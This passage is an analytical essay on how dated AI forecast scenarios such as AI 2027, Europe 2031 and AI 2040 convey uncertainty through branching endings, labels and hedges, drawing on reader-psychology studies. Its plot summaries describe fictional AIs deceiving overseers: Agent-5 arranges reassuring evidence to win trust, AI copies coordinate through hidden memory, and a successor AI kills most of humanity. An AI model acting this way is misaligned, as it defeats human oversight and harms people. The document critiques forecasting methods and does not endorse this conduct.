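| Packet | Readers | AI's effect on society is positive | Testing can make AI safe | People may lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral terms | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
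| Recommendation systems, neutral terms | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The clearest result is that the Doomsday group's rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85. The researchers asked the same question before and after, and the Bayes factor was about 147,000. The Bayes factor was 37 for testing and inconclusive for loss of control, where agreement fell after every packet. The wording probably explains much of that fall, because the later statements were more extreme. Participants first judged whether people might rely on AI too much, and afterwards whether people might be unable to turn it off.

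Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Doomsday readers used more human terms for the chatbot after reading than before. The researchers call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

They conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If that holds for scenarios, an AI killing most of humanity would affect readers more than its use of the word "I". But the experiment compared neutral explanations of ordinary products, and replacing "process" with "think" is a small change compared with having an AI say it is afraid. The researchers also note that a single session can't show the effects of repeated exposure, and that their sample may have been too small to detect a weak effect. Even if the style had no effect on readers, the objection about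 invented motives would remain, because it concerns what the story asserts.

### What the agent gets wrong

An AI narrator can be wrong about events, unlike an all-knowing narrator. Agent 002 expects to take control peacefully, but a chapter called "Failure" soon follows. It later finds that its simulations underestimated the death toll. These errors show readers that even a very intelligent forecaster can be wrong about the next few weeks.

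Near the end, the agent also admits, "It was pure coincidence that things turned out this way," because its successor might have appeared before remotely controlled factories existed. Few narrators of dated scenarios say so openly that events could have happened in a different order. The agent wonders what it would have done in that case, but soon decides that "probably not much would've changed" and returns to rebuilding the world. Readers would need a second version of the story, in which the successor came first, to find out whether it was right.

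## Stories with more than one ending

A branching scenario supplies that second version. Because its endings share a trunk, readers can see what difference the split makes.

In some dated AI scenarios, the ending depends on what a person or a committee chooses, so the scenario is partly an argument about what to choose. In others, it depends on a fact that nobody controls, such as whether a new training method works, and the endings are two answers to a forecasting question. Some scenarios mention a point where events could split but describe only one outcome.

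### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when the OpenBrain committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, using the same step-by-step method as for the story up to that point. It then added the slowdown ending, which starts from roughly the same premises.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running and tries some fixes that fail. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by arranging reassuring evidence, and within months it is advising most of the government. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree on a joint successor, and both countries celebrate the agreement as a peace deal. The joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

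In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, so the copies have to write to one another in English. Researchers ask isolated copies the same questions and get contradictory answers, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. By January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which the narrator calls aligned.

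The team found this ending harder to write, because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. Each solution creates another problem. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead over China. To regain the lead, the President uses an emergency law to shut down the AGI projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. A single group of executives and officials now controls the strongest AIs in America, and a few of them fantasize about taking over the world.

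The hopeful ending, the slowdown, therefore saves humanity from AI but leaves a few people with enormous power. Before this ending, the team warns readers on the website that it doesn't recommend the path. In the introduction to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project summed up its prediction in *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

The same evidence and the same leaked memo precede both endings, which split only on how a few committee members vote. After the vote, the slowdown succeeds because the isolated copies fail to agree on a story, researchers find a safe training method within about three months, and China considers going to war but doesn't. The slowdown could have failed at any of these points, but neither ending shows that.

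### Ten endings from five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios each have two endings. The Centre arranged them by how fast AI progresses and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced systems. It describes the arrangement as a guide because it didn't define the two dimensions precisely and could place each scenario only approximately.

The ending of the scenario "Plateau" depends on the result of FrontierAI's enormous training run. In "A bright winter", the result is disappointing and AI shares crash, but cheap tools keep spreading, and by 2029 people treat AI as just another tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the model is a success. A rival company, OmniAI, soon publishes the weights of a similar model (the numbers that make it work), so anyone can run it. In December 2027 a research collective removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated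 hacking follows.

In this scenario, technical failure leads to the better ending and success leads to chaos, so the two endings are harder to read as a reward for wise choices and a punishment for foolish ones. People's decisions still matter, but the important ones, including those open to policymakers, come partway through the second ending. OmniAI's managers argue fiercely over the safeguards they put on the model before releasing it, and European governments decline to restrict open models.

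The second ending also fits poorly with the scenario's opening assumptions, which include a hard limit on what greater scale can achieve. FrontierAI's new training method may explain the exception, but the ending still reopens a question that the assumptions had apparently settled.

Both endings for "Big AI", a scenario in which a few companies dominate, are troubling. In one, AI agents bring growth but neglect labour and ethics, and in the other a handful of firms become too powerful for governments to challenge. The Centre poses each ending as a "what if" question before narrating it as fact.

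The UK's Government Office for Science prepared scenarios for 2030 around the AI Safety Summit of 2023. They describe five separate futures, including "AI Disappoints" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The futures don't branch from a shared chain of events, so they don't all depend on the same events happening first. But readers also can't see which event would lead to one future instead of another.

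### A fork with one road

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) announces a fork and then follows one branch. It begins with real events from January 2025 to June 2026, seen through two invented characters: Caroline, who works at the European Commission, and her friend Christian, who runs a company in San Francisco. The text then states that speculation is starting, and the next chapter, dated August 2026, is titled "The fork".

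In *Europe 2031*, the German chancellor, the French president and the president of the Commission agree that Europe must respond to AI at once. Their technical advisers want to free data centre builders and their suppliers from regulation. Their political advisers warn that voters would punish this, and they ask for something more restrained. The leaders give the speech that the political advisers wrote. By March 2031 the White House is demanding control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, and Europe has only bad options left.

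Because the fork comes where the record ends, almost nothing before it is a forecast, and readers can reach the decision without accepting years of speculation. The decision was only two months away when the story came out in June 2026, whereas the vote in *AI 2027* was 30 months away when that scenario appeared. But the story then follows a single path for nearly five years.

Caroline's limited knowledge makes the forecast seem less omniscient. She watches the leaders' speech at home in Lille, and when she writes a memo asking for a contingency plan, her director promises to pass it on. The story returns to an all-knowing narrator to explain why leaders acted as they did. After the speech, for example, the chancellor and the president tell each other in private that they did what was possible, which Caroline couldn't have heard.

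An earlier version of *Europe 2031*, apparently an unfinished draft, had two branches, "The Drift" and "The Fight". "The Drift" is much like the published story. In "The Fight", the more hopeful branch, the leaders give the speech that the technical advisers wrote. The branch is meant to follow a serious European strategy and its political costs, but it stops after a few lines. The reason may be a lack of time, or a decision that a warning would work better alone.

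In the published version, Caroline looks back on that path with regret in the epilogue, set in 2034, when an AI interviews her for a historical record. She says that Europe could have raised its share of the world's AI computing power from 5 per cent to 15 or perhaps 20 per cent in five years. This would have required special zones where builders got permits in three months instead of two years. She adds that leaders who spent everything on the plan might have lost power to populists, who would have reversed it and left Europe worse off.

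A character can express doubts about the better path that have no place in a fully written hopeful ending, where the plan has already worked. The interviewer tells Caroline that he doesn't believe her careful account, and she ends in tears, insisting that "It could have been done. Not certainly." The scene emphasizes her regret more than her doubts.

The authors sound surer than Caroline when they write in their own voice. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* quotes them as saying that even in 2026 the continent "could still have changed course". The summary of *Europe 2031* gives five recommendations instead of a second ending, including heavy investment in computing power and a coalition of middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. The recommendations are harder to test than the story, because the story works out how Washington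 would respond to a divided Europe but not to the coalition.

One reply, *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, argues that American companies and officials are already exploiting Europe's technological weakness to win deregulation. If so, the technical advisers' proposed way out might lead to another kind of dependence. A written second branch would have had to address that possibility.

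### One plan among five

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project contrasts its Plan A with four alternatives, plans B, C, D and S. It calls them the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. The main story follows Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

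The team presents the plan as a recommendation but does predict the effects that follow in the story. The scenario is therefore a conditional forecast of what the team would expect if governments followed the plan. In *AI 2027*, the team was also trying to predict what the people in charge would choose.

The team says it wrote out a hopeful path in full because it thinks most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny". If nobody can write a believable path to success, that is a warning about the plan, but a believable path may only show that the writer is good at coming up with plausible causes.

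| Work | When the paths divide | What divides them | How the other path appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | October 2027 | A committee's vote | A full second ending |
| *The future of AI*, "Plateau" | Mid-2027 | The result of a training run | A full second ending |
| *Europe 2031* | August 2026 | Which advisers the leaders follow | Regrets in an epilogue, then recommendations |
| *AI 2040* | 2029 | Whether governments make a deal | A comparison with four other plans |

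### What the endings add up to

Suppose the trunk of a scenario has a 15 per cent chance of happening, and the committee then has a 60 per cent chance of voting to press on and a 40 per cent chance of voting to slow down. Pressing on then has an overall probability of 0.15 × 0.60, or 9 per cent, and slowing down has one of 6 per cent. In the other 85 per cent of futures, events depart from the trunk before the vote, and the scenario shows none of them.

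The second ending raised the share of futures covered from 9 to 15 per cent. More endings couldn't raise it further, because under the conjunction rule no continuation can be more likely than the shared opening it follows.

Even these figures overstate how likely each ending is, because they cover every future in which the committee votes a certain way, whereas each ending also includes a particular outcome. Suppose that people lose control of AI 90 per cent of the time if the committee presses on, and 50 per cent of the time if it slows down. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

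| What happens | Calculation | Probability | Does the scenario show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee presses on, and people lose control | 15% × 60% × 90% | 8.1% | Yes, as the race ending |
| The committee presses on, and people keep control | 15% × 60% × 10% | 0.9% | No |
| The committee slows down, and people keep control | 15% × 40% × 50% | 3% | Yes, as the slowdown ending |
| The committee slows down, and people lose control | 15% × 40% × 50% | 3% | No |
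| Events leave the trunk before the vote | 100% − 15% | 85% | No |

On these figures, the advice to slow down is sound, since it raises the chance of keeping control from 10 to 50 per cent. But the two endings make the chance seem to rise from zero to 100 per cent, because readers see only a case in which slowing down works.

A writer can cover more futures by splitting the story earlier. If each step before the split has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the story has a 51 per cent chance of being on course after three steps, but only 11 per cent after ten. An early split takes more work, because the writer has to tell more of each branch separately. Repeated splits soon become impractical, since three yes-or-no questions in a row already lead to eight stories.

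The branches could also differ in timing. *AI 2027* follows two outcomes of a vote in October 2027 but has no branch in which a similar vote takes place in 2031, although its authors' median dates were later than 2027. A slower branch would have shown readers this doubt about timing. The Centre for Future Generations varied the speed of progress across separate scenarios, not between the endings of one.

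### Why two endings look like even odds

*AI 2027* gives no probabilities where its story splits, so readers have to supply their own. Their estimates may depend on how the story divides up the possibilities, even when the evidence is the same. Researchers call this effect partition dependence.

In 2003, the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, and the second suggests seven. Answers to the first question moved towards a half, and answers to the second moved towards a seventh.

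Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found the same pattern in 2005 when they asked people to assign probabilities to a list of outcomes. People seemed to start with equal probabilities for every outcome and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, although experts in decision analysis showed it too.

If readers of scenarios do the same, they will start by giving each ending of *AI 2027* a 50 per cent chance. That would probably overstate the chance of the slowdown, which was written second, as a hopeful alternative to the race ending. The way a scenario divides up the possible outcomes would then affect readers' estimates as much as its arguments do. Splitting the race ending into an AI takeover, a war and a human dictatorship, while leaving the slowdown whole, would tempt readers to lower the slowdown's chance from 50 to 25 per cent.

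Forgetting the futures off the trunk is a bigger mistake than misjudging the odds at the split. With the invented figures above, a reader who gives each ending 50 per cent instead of 60 and 40 is only slightly wrong, but if she also forgets the 85 per cent of futures off the trunk, she will give the race ending more than five times the probability she should. Earlier research gives reason to expect that readers will forget them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people should have moved all the missing probability to the category for other problems, but they moved only a small part of it.

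A scenario with two endings usually has no category for other outcomes. The AI Futures Project's own summary of *AI 2027* presented the endings as "either" and "or", which left no room for any other. A writer could fix this simply by adding a third box at the split to note that most futures never reach this point and to give a rough figure. Readers might not remember the box, though, because it would have no story.

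These experiments asked people for probabilities about weather and broken cars, and nobody in them read a narrative. Many readers of a scenario may never think in percentages. But a reader who comes away thinking "it could go either way" has still absorbed something like even odds.

### A choice or a lesson

The main argument for a second ending is that it shows people can change the outcome, which answers the objection that a single story makes the future look inevitable. *AI 2027* shows this for one decision, but branching only there may make all the other decisions look settled.

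Both endings of AI 2027 include moments where the story could have branched again. In the race ending, in November 2027, the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning, and "He nods." In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider doing nothing, going to war, stopping AI development completely, merging the two countries' research, and setting up an international regulator. The narrator reports that "What ends up happening is the first option: Nothing." A reader looking for ways to avoid disaster might learn more from these moments than from the committee's vote that separates the two endings.

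The argument against giving a scenario both a good and a bad ending is that it turns a forecast into a moral lesson. Readers can see which choice the writer wants them to prefer, and the disaster becomes the result of ignoring the writer's advice. The objection is strongest when a decision divides the paths and one of them is plainly better. It hardly applies to "Plateau" or "Big AI". *AI 2027* is somewhere in between, because its better ending has a dark side that many readers will miss. A lesson is also not always a fault. *Europe 2031* says openly that it is meant to shake the continent into action, and readers can judge the story accordingly.

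Readers might also care more about a choice if they made it themselves, as Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang hoped when they asked for something like a choose-your-own-adventure book. The evidence is mixed. The psychologists Melanie Green and Keenan Jenkins argued in 2014 that choosing what a character does can make people feel responsible for what happens to that character. But in an experiment that Peter Vorderer, Silvia Knobloch and Holger Schramm reported in 2001, where some viewers could influence the plot of a television film and others only watched, the effect depended on the viewer. Those with more mental capacity to spare enjoyed the interactive film more, while those with less were better entertained when they only watched.

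None of the dated scenarios goes that far. Visitors to the *AI 2027* website choose which ending to read, and visitors to the Centre's site click on cards, but they don't cast the vote or train the model. A visitor to the *AI 2027* website may also open one ending and leave, and so read a story with a single outcome. The print edition reduces this risk by placing the race ending before the slowdown.

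## Showing uncertainty inside the story and around it

An author who writes a single ending can still state doubts outside the story, in a preface, a footnote or a later correction. *AI 2027*, the Citrini memo and *AI 2040* all come with such statements, but the assurances differ, and some statements are much easier to miss than others.

### What the labels promise

In the introduction to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project describes its goal as "predictive accuracy", which doesn't tell readers how accurate the writers think the scenario is. In a footnote to the same sentence, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this and "hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Anyone who quotes only the main text leaves out that hope.

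Another footnote, attached to the words "best guess", explains that the story depicts roughly the team's modal year and that the team's median is somewhat later. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added this information to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", presumably because too many readers had missed the footnote. By then people had reposted parts of the scenario on forums, and changing the website doesn't update those copies.

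Two other corrections are harder to find because they are in a box beside the March 2027 chapter. The box explains why the team forecast a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, for early that year. In July 2025 the team added that its updated forecast had moved the median a year and a half later. In December it replaced a graph because it had made a mistake in generating the original curve, and mentioned that Lifland's median, after allowing for factors outside the model, had been 2030. In the story, Agent-3 still becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Changing that month would have meant rewriting every later chapter.

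According to the Japanese website Timewell, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when work on *AI 2027* began, meaning the year by which he gave roughly even odds, and it was the team's mode, or single most likely year, by publication. A statement about probability therefore needs its own date. Timewell adds that 2030, the default year in *AI 2040*, was the median of Thomas Larsen, another co-author, when work on that scenario began, and that the team wanted to spread its scenarios across its uncertainty. Readers need both scenarios to see a rough range rather than a single year.

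In a short preface, CitriniResearch calls its piece "a scenario, not a prediction", a label compatible with almost any probability. But the firm also hopes there that readers will be better prepared for "potential left tail risks", investors' jargon for unlikely events with very bad results. This implies that it thought the crash in its scenario improbable, though only readers who know the jargon will see that.

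The preface is also much shorter than the story. In the audio version by the podcast Askwho Casts AI, the introduction lasts 56 seconds and the memo nearly 56 minutes. Someone who starts listening a minute late misses the introduction and hears only the memo, which is presented as news from 2028.

When a scenario isn't labelled as one, reporters can make that clear in their own wording. Fortune repeated the memo's 38 per cent fall in the S&P 500, but wrote that the piece "describes a world in which" it happens. Bloomberg wrote that the researchers "imagine" their scenario. A screenshot of the memo's opening lines doesn't include this kind of wording.

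The AI Futures Project says it put "Plan A" in the title of *AI 2040* because the scenario is a recommendation. The recommendation covers only the plan itself, and the group describes the plan's effects as predictions in the introduction.

That distinction is hard to preserve in a quotation. In the story, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. This prediction applies only to a world that has adopted the plan, but a reader who sees the figure alone can't tell that. The website's description for search engines also blurs the distinction by beginning "A detailed forecast and recommendation".

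### Whether readers take notice

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) tested whether labeling a story as fact or fiction changes what people take from it. They gave 97 undergraduates a nine-page account of a girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death at a shopping mall. Some students read a version in narrow columns, labeled in bold at the top as coming from an Ohio newspaper. Others read a version labeled as a short story from a fiction magazine, with a note that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The students then answered questions, including how often such stabbings happen and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

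The label made no significant difference to the students' beliefs or to how absorbed they were in the story, which the researchers call transportation. Students who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's implications, for instance that stabbings are common, though the differences were small and not all were statistically reliable. Three further experiments, with 69, 274 and 258 participants, generally found the same pattern.

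Many students also failed to register the label. After the researchers excluded two careless readers, 32 of the remaining 95 got the story's status wrong or said they didn't know it, only minutes after reading a bold announcement on the first page. A footnote on a website is far less conspicuous. Among the 63 who remembered correctly, the only significant difference was unexpected, with those who thought the story was fiction giving higher estimates of violence.

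The experiment is limited evidence about scenarios. With so few participants, it could have missed a modest effect. The story was also realistic, and in fact true, so readers could learn something about malls from it even if they thought it was fiction. The researchers varied whether readers were told the events had happened, whereas a scenario's author needs to convey how likely events are.

Green and Brock's explanation applies more directly to scenarios. They draw on Daniel Gilbert's idea that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes effort, which absorbed readers are less likely to make. In their second experiment, more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story. In the fourth, instructions that made readers less absorbed also made their beliefs less consistent with the story. Green and Appel's (2024) review of later research still lists reduced resistance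 to persuasion as a possible result of absorption.

If this is right, interrupting a story might do more than labelling it. Kokotajlo's bracketed correction in *What 2026 looks like* and Aric Floyd's real-world notes in the 80,000 Hours video both interrupt their stories. But these interruptions also reduce the absorption that led the writer to choose a story.

Fiction can also teach people false facts. Green and Brock cite a 1991 study in which Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice showed that readers seemed to absorb claims such as "mental illness is contagious" from a story. Readers of a scenario might likewise absorb a claim about the present that the narrator mentions in passing. In January 2027, for example, the narrator of *AI 2027* refers to "legions" of Chinese spies who have infiltrated OpenBrain for years, a period that includes the time when the scenario came out. A reader who treats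 the events of 2027 as a story might still come away believing that AI companies are full of spies today. The claim may be true, but readers can't tell from the word "scenario" whether the authors are asserting it.

Psychologists disagree about how long beliefs formed from stories last. General theories of persuasion predict that they fade, because readers haven't thought hard about them. Some theories of persuasion through stories predict that they grow stronger with time.

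Calling something fiction may also make people less careful. *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling* (Chung, Garst and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments in which 392 students read a speech presented as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Those who thought the speech was real seemed to examine it more critically, but the two groups were equally persuaded. Labeling a scenario "not a prediction" might similarly lead readers to check it less without believing it less. But the students read a speech, and an absorbing story may discourage checking whatever its label.

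Appel and Maleckar discuss a third category besides fact and fiction, the fake. They use the literary term paratext for the surrounding material that tells readers which kind they are reading. The Citrini memo shows how easily fiction can become a fake. Its invented Bloomberg headlines are openly fictional when read with the preface, but a headline copied without the preface becomes a fake, even though CitriniResearch never intended one.

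### Ranges and vague words

Writers who state their uncertainty can use a number or a phrase. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of people out of work at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure, some also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and some read that there was uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

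The table shows average ratings across the three topics, with higher numbers meaning more uncertainty or more trust.

| What followed the estimate | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A minimum and a maximum | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it or in the writers. The vague sentence reduced trust in both. A second experiment confirmed the results for the number, but this time the vague sentence didn't reduce trust in the writers.

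The vague sentence closely resembles the November note in *AI 2027*, where the team wrote that its medians were "somewhat longer". The team could have given years. If the result carries over, "Lifland's median was 2030" would have told readers more and reduced their trust less. Less trust isn't always bad, since a reader who becomes more doubtful about the exact month of an event in 2027 has understood the note correctly.

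In the second experiment, some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Without anything to compare the range with, they seem to have learned that the estimate was uncertain but not how uncertain. The *AI 2027* team's range, up to about five times slower or faster, might strike readers much as a range of up to two times slower or faster would have.

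These experiments concerned facts about the past and present, and forecasts may be different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later study, describes research in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number. It also reports that words such as "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible. So a few hedges in a scenario might do little harm to its authors' reputation, though this doesn't show that hedges change what readers believe.

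### Doubt inside the telling

Hedged verbs are the simplest way to show doubt inside the story, but they soon make the plot hard to continue. If two governments "may" sign a treaty in one chapter, the writer can't describe life under the treaty in the next without assuming that they did. *AI 2027* leaves some points in doubt where nothing later depends on them. In January 2027, for example, how well an escaped Agent-2 could pursue its goals is "unknown and in doubt", but Agent-2 never escapes. People also interpret "likely" and "unlikely" very differently, as van der Bles and colleagues note from earlier research, so a story full of such words would leave readers with different forecasts.

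A narrator can give a range, such as a company's lead of three to nine months, until a decision depends on the figure. When OpenBrain's leaders debate a pause in *AI 2027*, they need a definite threat to weigh, so *AI 2027* puts their Chinese rival "just two months behind". A writer could give a range for a death toll or a share price more easily than for a date, because the timing of every later event depends on the earlier dates.

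A writer could show uncertainty most exactly by printing beside each chapter title the probability that its main event happens, given the events of the earlier chapters. *AI 2027* and the Citrini memo don't do this, but investment firms give probabilities for whole scenarios. Aberdeen Investments gives a 15 per cent probability to a scenario in which spending on AI collapses and the United States goes into recession. After the Citrini memo, it added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs". Its probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent because, as it explains to readers, the scenarios can overlap and several could happen within three years. This is valid, unlike the totals above 100 per cent that Tetlock's experts gave for mutually exclusive outcomes.

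A probability is harder to attach to a story that spans several years than to a paragraph about a recession, because readers may not know whether it refers to the ending, the dates or every detail.

Disagreements between characters are easier to read than percentages, and *AI 2027* has many characters who disagree. The President's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what it implies, and OpenBrain's researchers disagree about what their AIs want. The narrator later settles the second question. The authors themselves disagreed about timing, but no character voices that disagreement. A researcher at OpenBrain could have told her colleagues in 2026 that, like Lifland, she expected a superhuman coder in 2030.

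But in the story she would have been wrong within a year. This is a general weakness of using characters to show doubt, because the plot settles who was right. In July 2027, the narrator mentions sceptics who "are still pointing out" what the latest AI can't do, and by then a reader knows they have missed the point. A sceptic in a story about rapid progress can make the author look less uncertain, because readers watch the objection fail. The writer can avoid this only by leaving some disputes unsettled or letting the doubters win a few.

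Missing records, which suit a historian, can leave a cause or a date open but not the event itself.

Surprises are difficult for a different reason, since any particular surprise is unlikely. *AI 2027* partly solves this in a footnote. When AI becomes the American government's second-highest priority, the footnote gives first place to whatever crisis is under way, perhaps a war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home. An unnamed crisis is much more probable than any named one, so mentioning it barely lowers the forecast's probability. But the crisis has no effect on the plot. A writer could go further and let "the crisis of that spring" delay a training run by four months without saying what it was. Readers would find this odd, because an all-knowing narrator should know.

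*AI 2027* also uses notes to mark which details matter. Its authors write in one footnote that they are "not at all confident" about the type of contract the Defense Department signs with OpenBrain, and that they chose one to be concrete. Nothing important depends on that choice. A box about how Agent-3 thinks covers an assumption that does matter, which is that AIs will stop reasoning in English and use a form that people can't read. The box explains that other developments could have a similar effect, but acknowledges that AIs might still be reasoning in mostly honest English when they automate research, in which case the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Such notes are more useful than a general warning that everything is guesswork, because they show critics which assumptions to challenge.

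### One forecast written four ways

Suppose an author judges, from today, that there is a 25 per cent chance that the United States and China will sign an agreement in 2029 limiting the largest training runs. The figure is invented. She first has to decide whether the signing belongs in the story at all. In three futures out of four, nobody signs in 2029, so a writer who asks only what is likeliest to happen that year will leave it out. If she asks which year is the likeliest for a signing, 2029 may still win. Suppose that she includes it, and begins with an all-knowing narrator:

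> June 2029. In Geneva, the two presidents sign an agreement that limits the largest training runs. Each privately expects the other to cheat.

This version is the easiest to read, but the story itself can't include the 25 per cent chance, because a narrator who says the presidents "might" sign no longer knows everything. The number has to go in a note, such as "We give a 25 per cent chance to a signing in 2029. June and Geneva are only placeholders." The note's second sentence matters because the month, the city and the private thoughts all make the passage less probable than the forecast. Readers who skip the note, or see the passage quoted without it, will see a treaty and a date but not the probability.

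A historian can mention the odds without leaving the story:

> The agreement of 2029 now looks inevitable, but few people expected it. That January, diplomats in a survey put the chance of a signature within the year at one in four.

The passage keeps the number but changes its meaning. The author's 25 per cent covers all the futures she can imagine from today, while the diplomats are judging from January 2029, after the events of the earlier chapters. If those events include an accident that frightened both governments, an honest survey might give 60 per cent, although the author's own figure is still 25. She would again need a note to explain the difference. The passage is also slower to read, and readers learn from its first three words that the agreement happened.

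An AI narrator can make the forecast itself:

> They keep asking me whether the presidents will sign this year. I say one chance in four, though I have misjudged both of them before. If they sign, they will limit whatever comes after me, so I may be biased.

Here the 25 per cent is still a forecast, because the narrator speaks before the outcome. It remains one if the story ends there, but if a later chapter shows whether the presidents sign, the number becomes a remark from the past. Some readers will discount a figure from an AI with an interest in the result, while others may trust it more than they would trust one from the author, because they assume a very intelligent machine calculated it. The author can't steer readers towards either reaction without adding another note.

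In a branching scenario, the odds can go at the split:

> By October 2029 the delegations disagree about only one clause. In Ending A they settle it and sign, and in Ending B they fly home and the companies order more chips.

Each ending's label should distinguish its probability from the point where the story splits from its probability today. Suppose the author gives the signing in Ending A a 25 per cent chance of happening in 2029. The author also thinks the talks have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the split by October, and that there can be no signing in 2029 if they don't. Ending A then has a 50 per cent chance from the split and a 25 per cent chance from today, and so does Ending B. The remaining 50 per cent belongs to futures in which the talks never come close. Printing "25 per cent" beside Ending A and "75 per cent" beside Ending B would be right only if the talks were certain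 to reach the split. An accurate, if clumsy, label for Ending A is "50 per cent from here, 25 per cent from today".

The story in *AI 2040* includes a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that its authors give Plan A a chance of 3 to 15 per cent and put the chance that the deal collapses or weakens within ten years at about 48 per cent. If the second figure assumes that the deal has been made, the chance of a deal that lasts ten years without weakening is only about 2 to 8 per cent. Timewell gives the same range for Plan A and reports 25 to 50 per cent for Plan D, one of the alternatives that the main story doesn't follow. The authors state these doubts plainly, but outside the story.

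The story is also hard to update when an author changes his mind. According to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules.

A percentage doesn't explain why an event might not happen. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker system they controlled to a stronger one they had to share. An author who agreed could have a Chinese negotiator make that argument. This would give readers a reason for doubt, but they would still need a figure such as "25 per cent" to know how much doubt the author has.

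## How readers responded

Doubts that an author publishes alongside a story help only the people who read and remember them. Most of what we know about readers of *AI 2027* comes from its authors and from people who published their reactions. The latter are mainly journalists, bloggers and critics, who may differ from the many readers who wrote nothing.

### Who read *AI 2027*

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Kokotajlo and Alexander. Members of the team also gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The number of visitors doesn't show how many finished the story or opened a footnote. The later video retelling reached about ten times as many people as the website had in those first weeks.

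Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), and could recognize himself in it as the winner of the 2028 election. SHRM, an American human resources organization, lists the scenario as a resource for employers and educators preparing for AI's effects on work.

Visitors to the AI 2027 website see the story before the numerical forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, described the forecasts as something people find if they click through to the appendices. In the story, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power. Lifland said in the interview that he thought the team had given this outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%". By that estimate, the AIs were much likelier to end up with some other goal, but readers of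 the story alone learn only what Agent-4 wants.

Several readers found the story frightening. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo on his podcast *Interesting Times* that it had given him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts". The blogger W. F. Twyman recalled in *The Good News* that he was "stunned into existential dread". The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed it as science fiction and compared it to a Netflix thriller.

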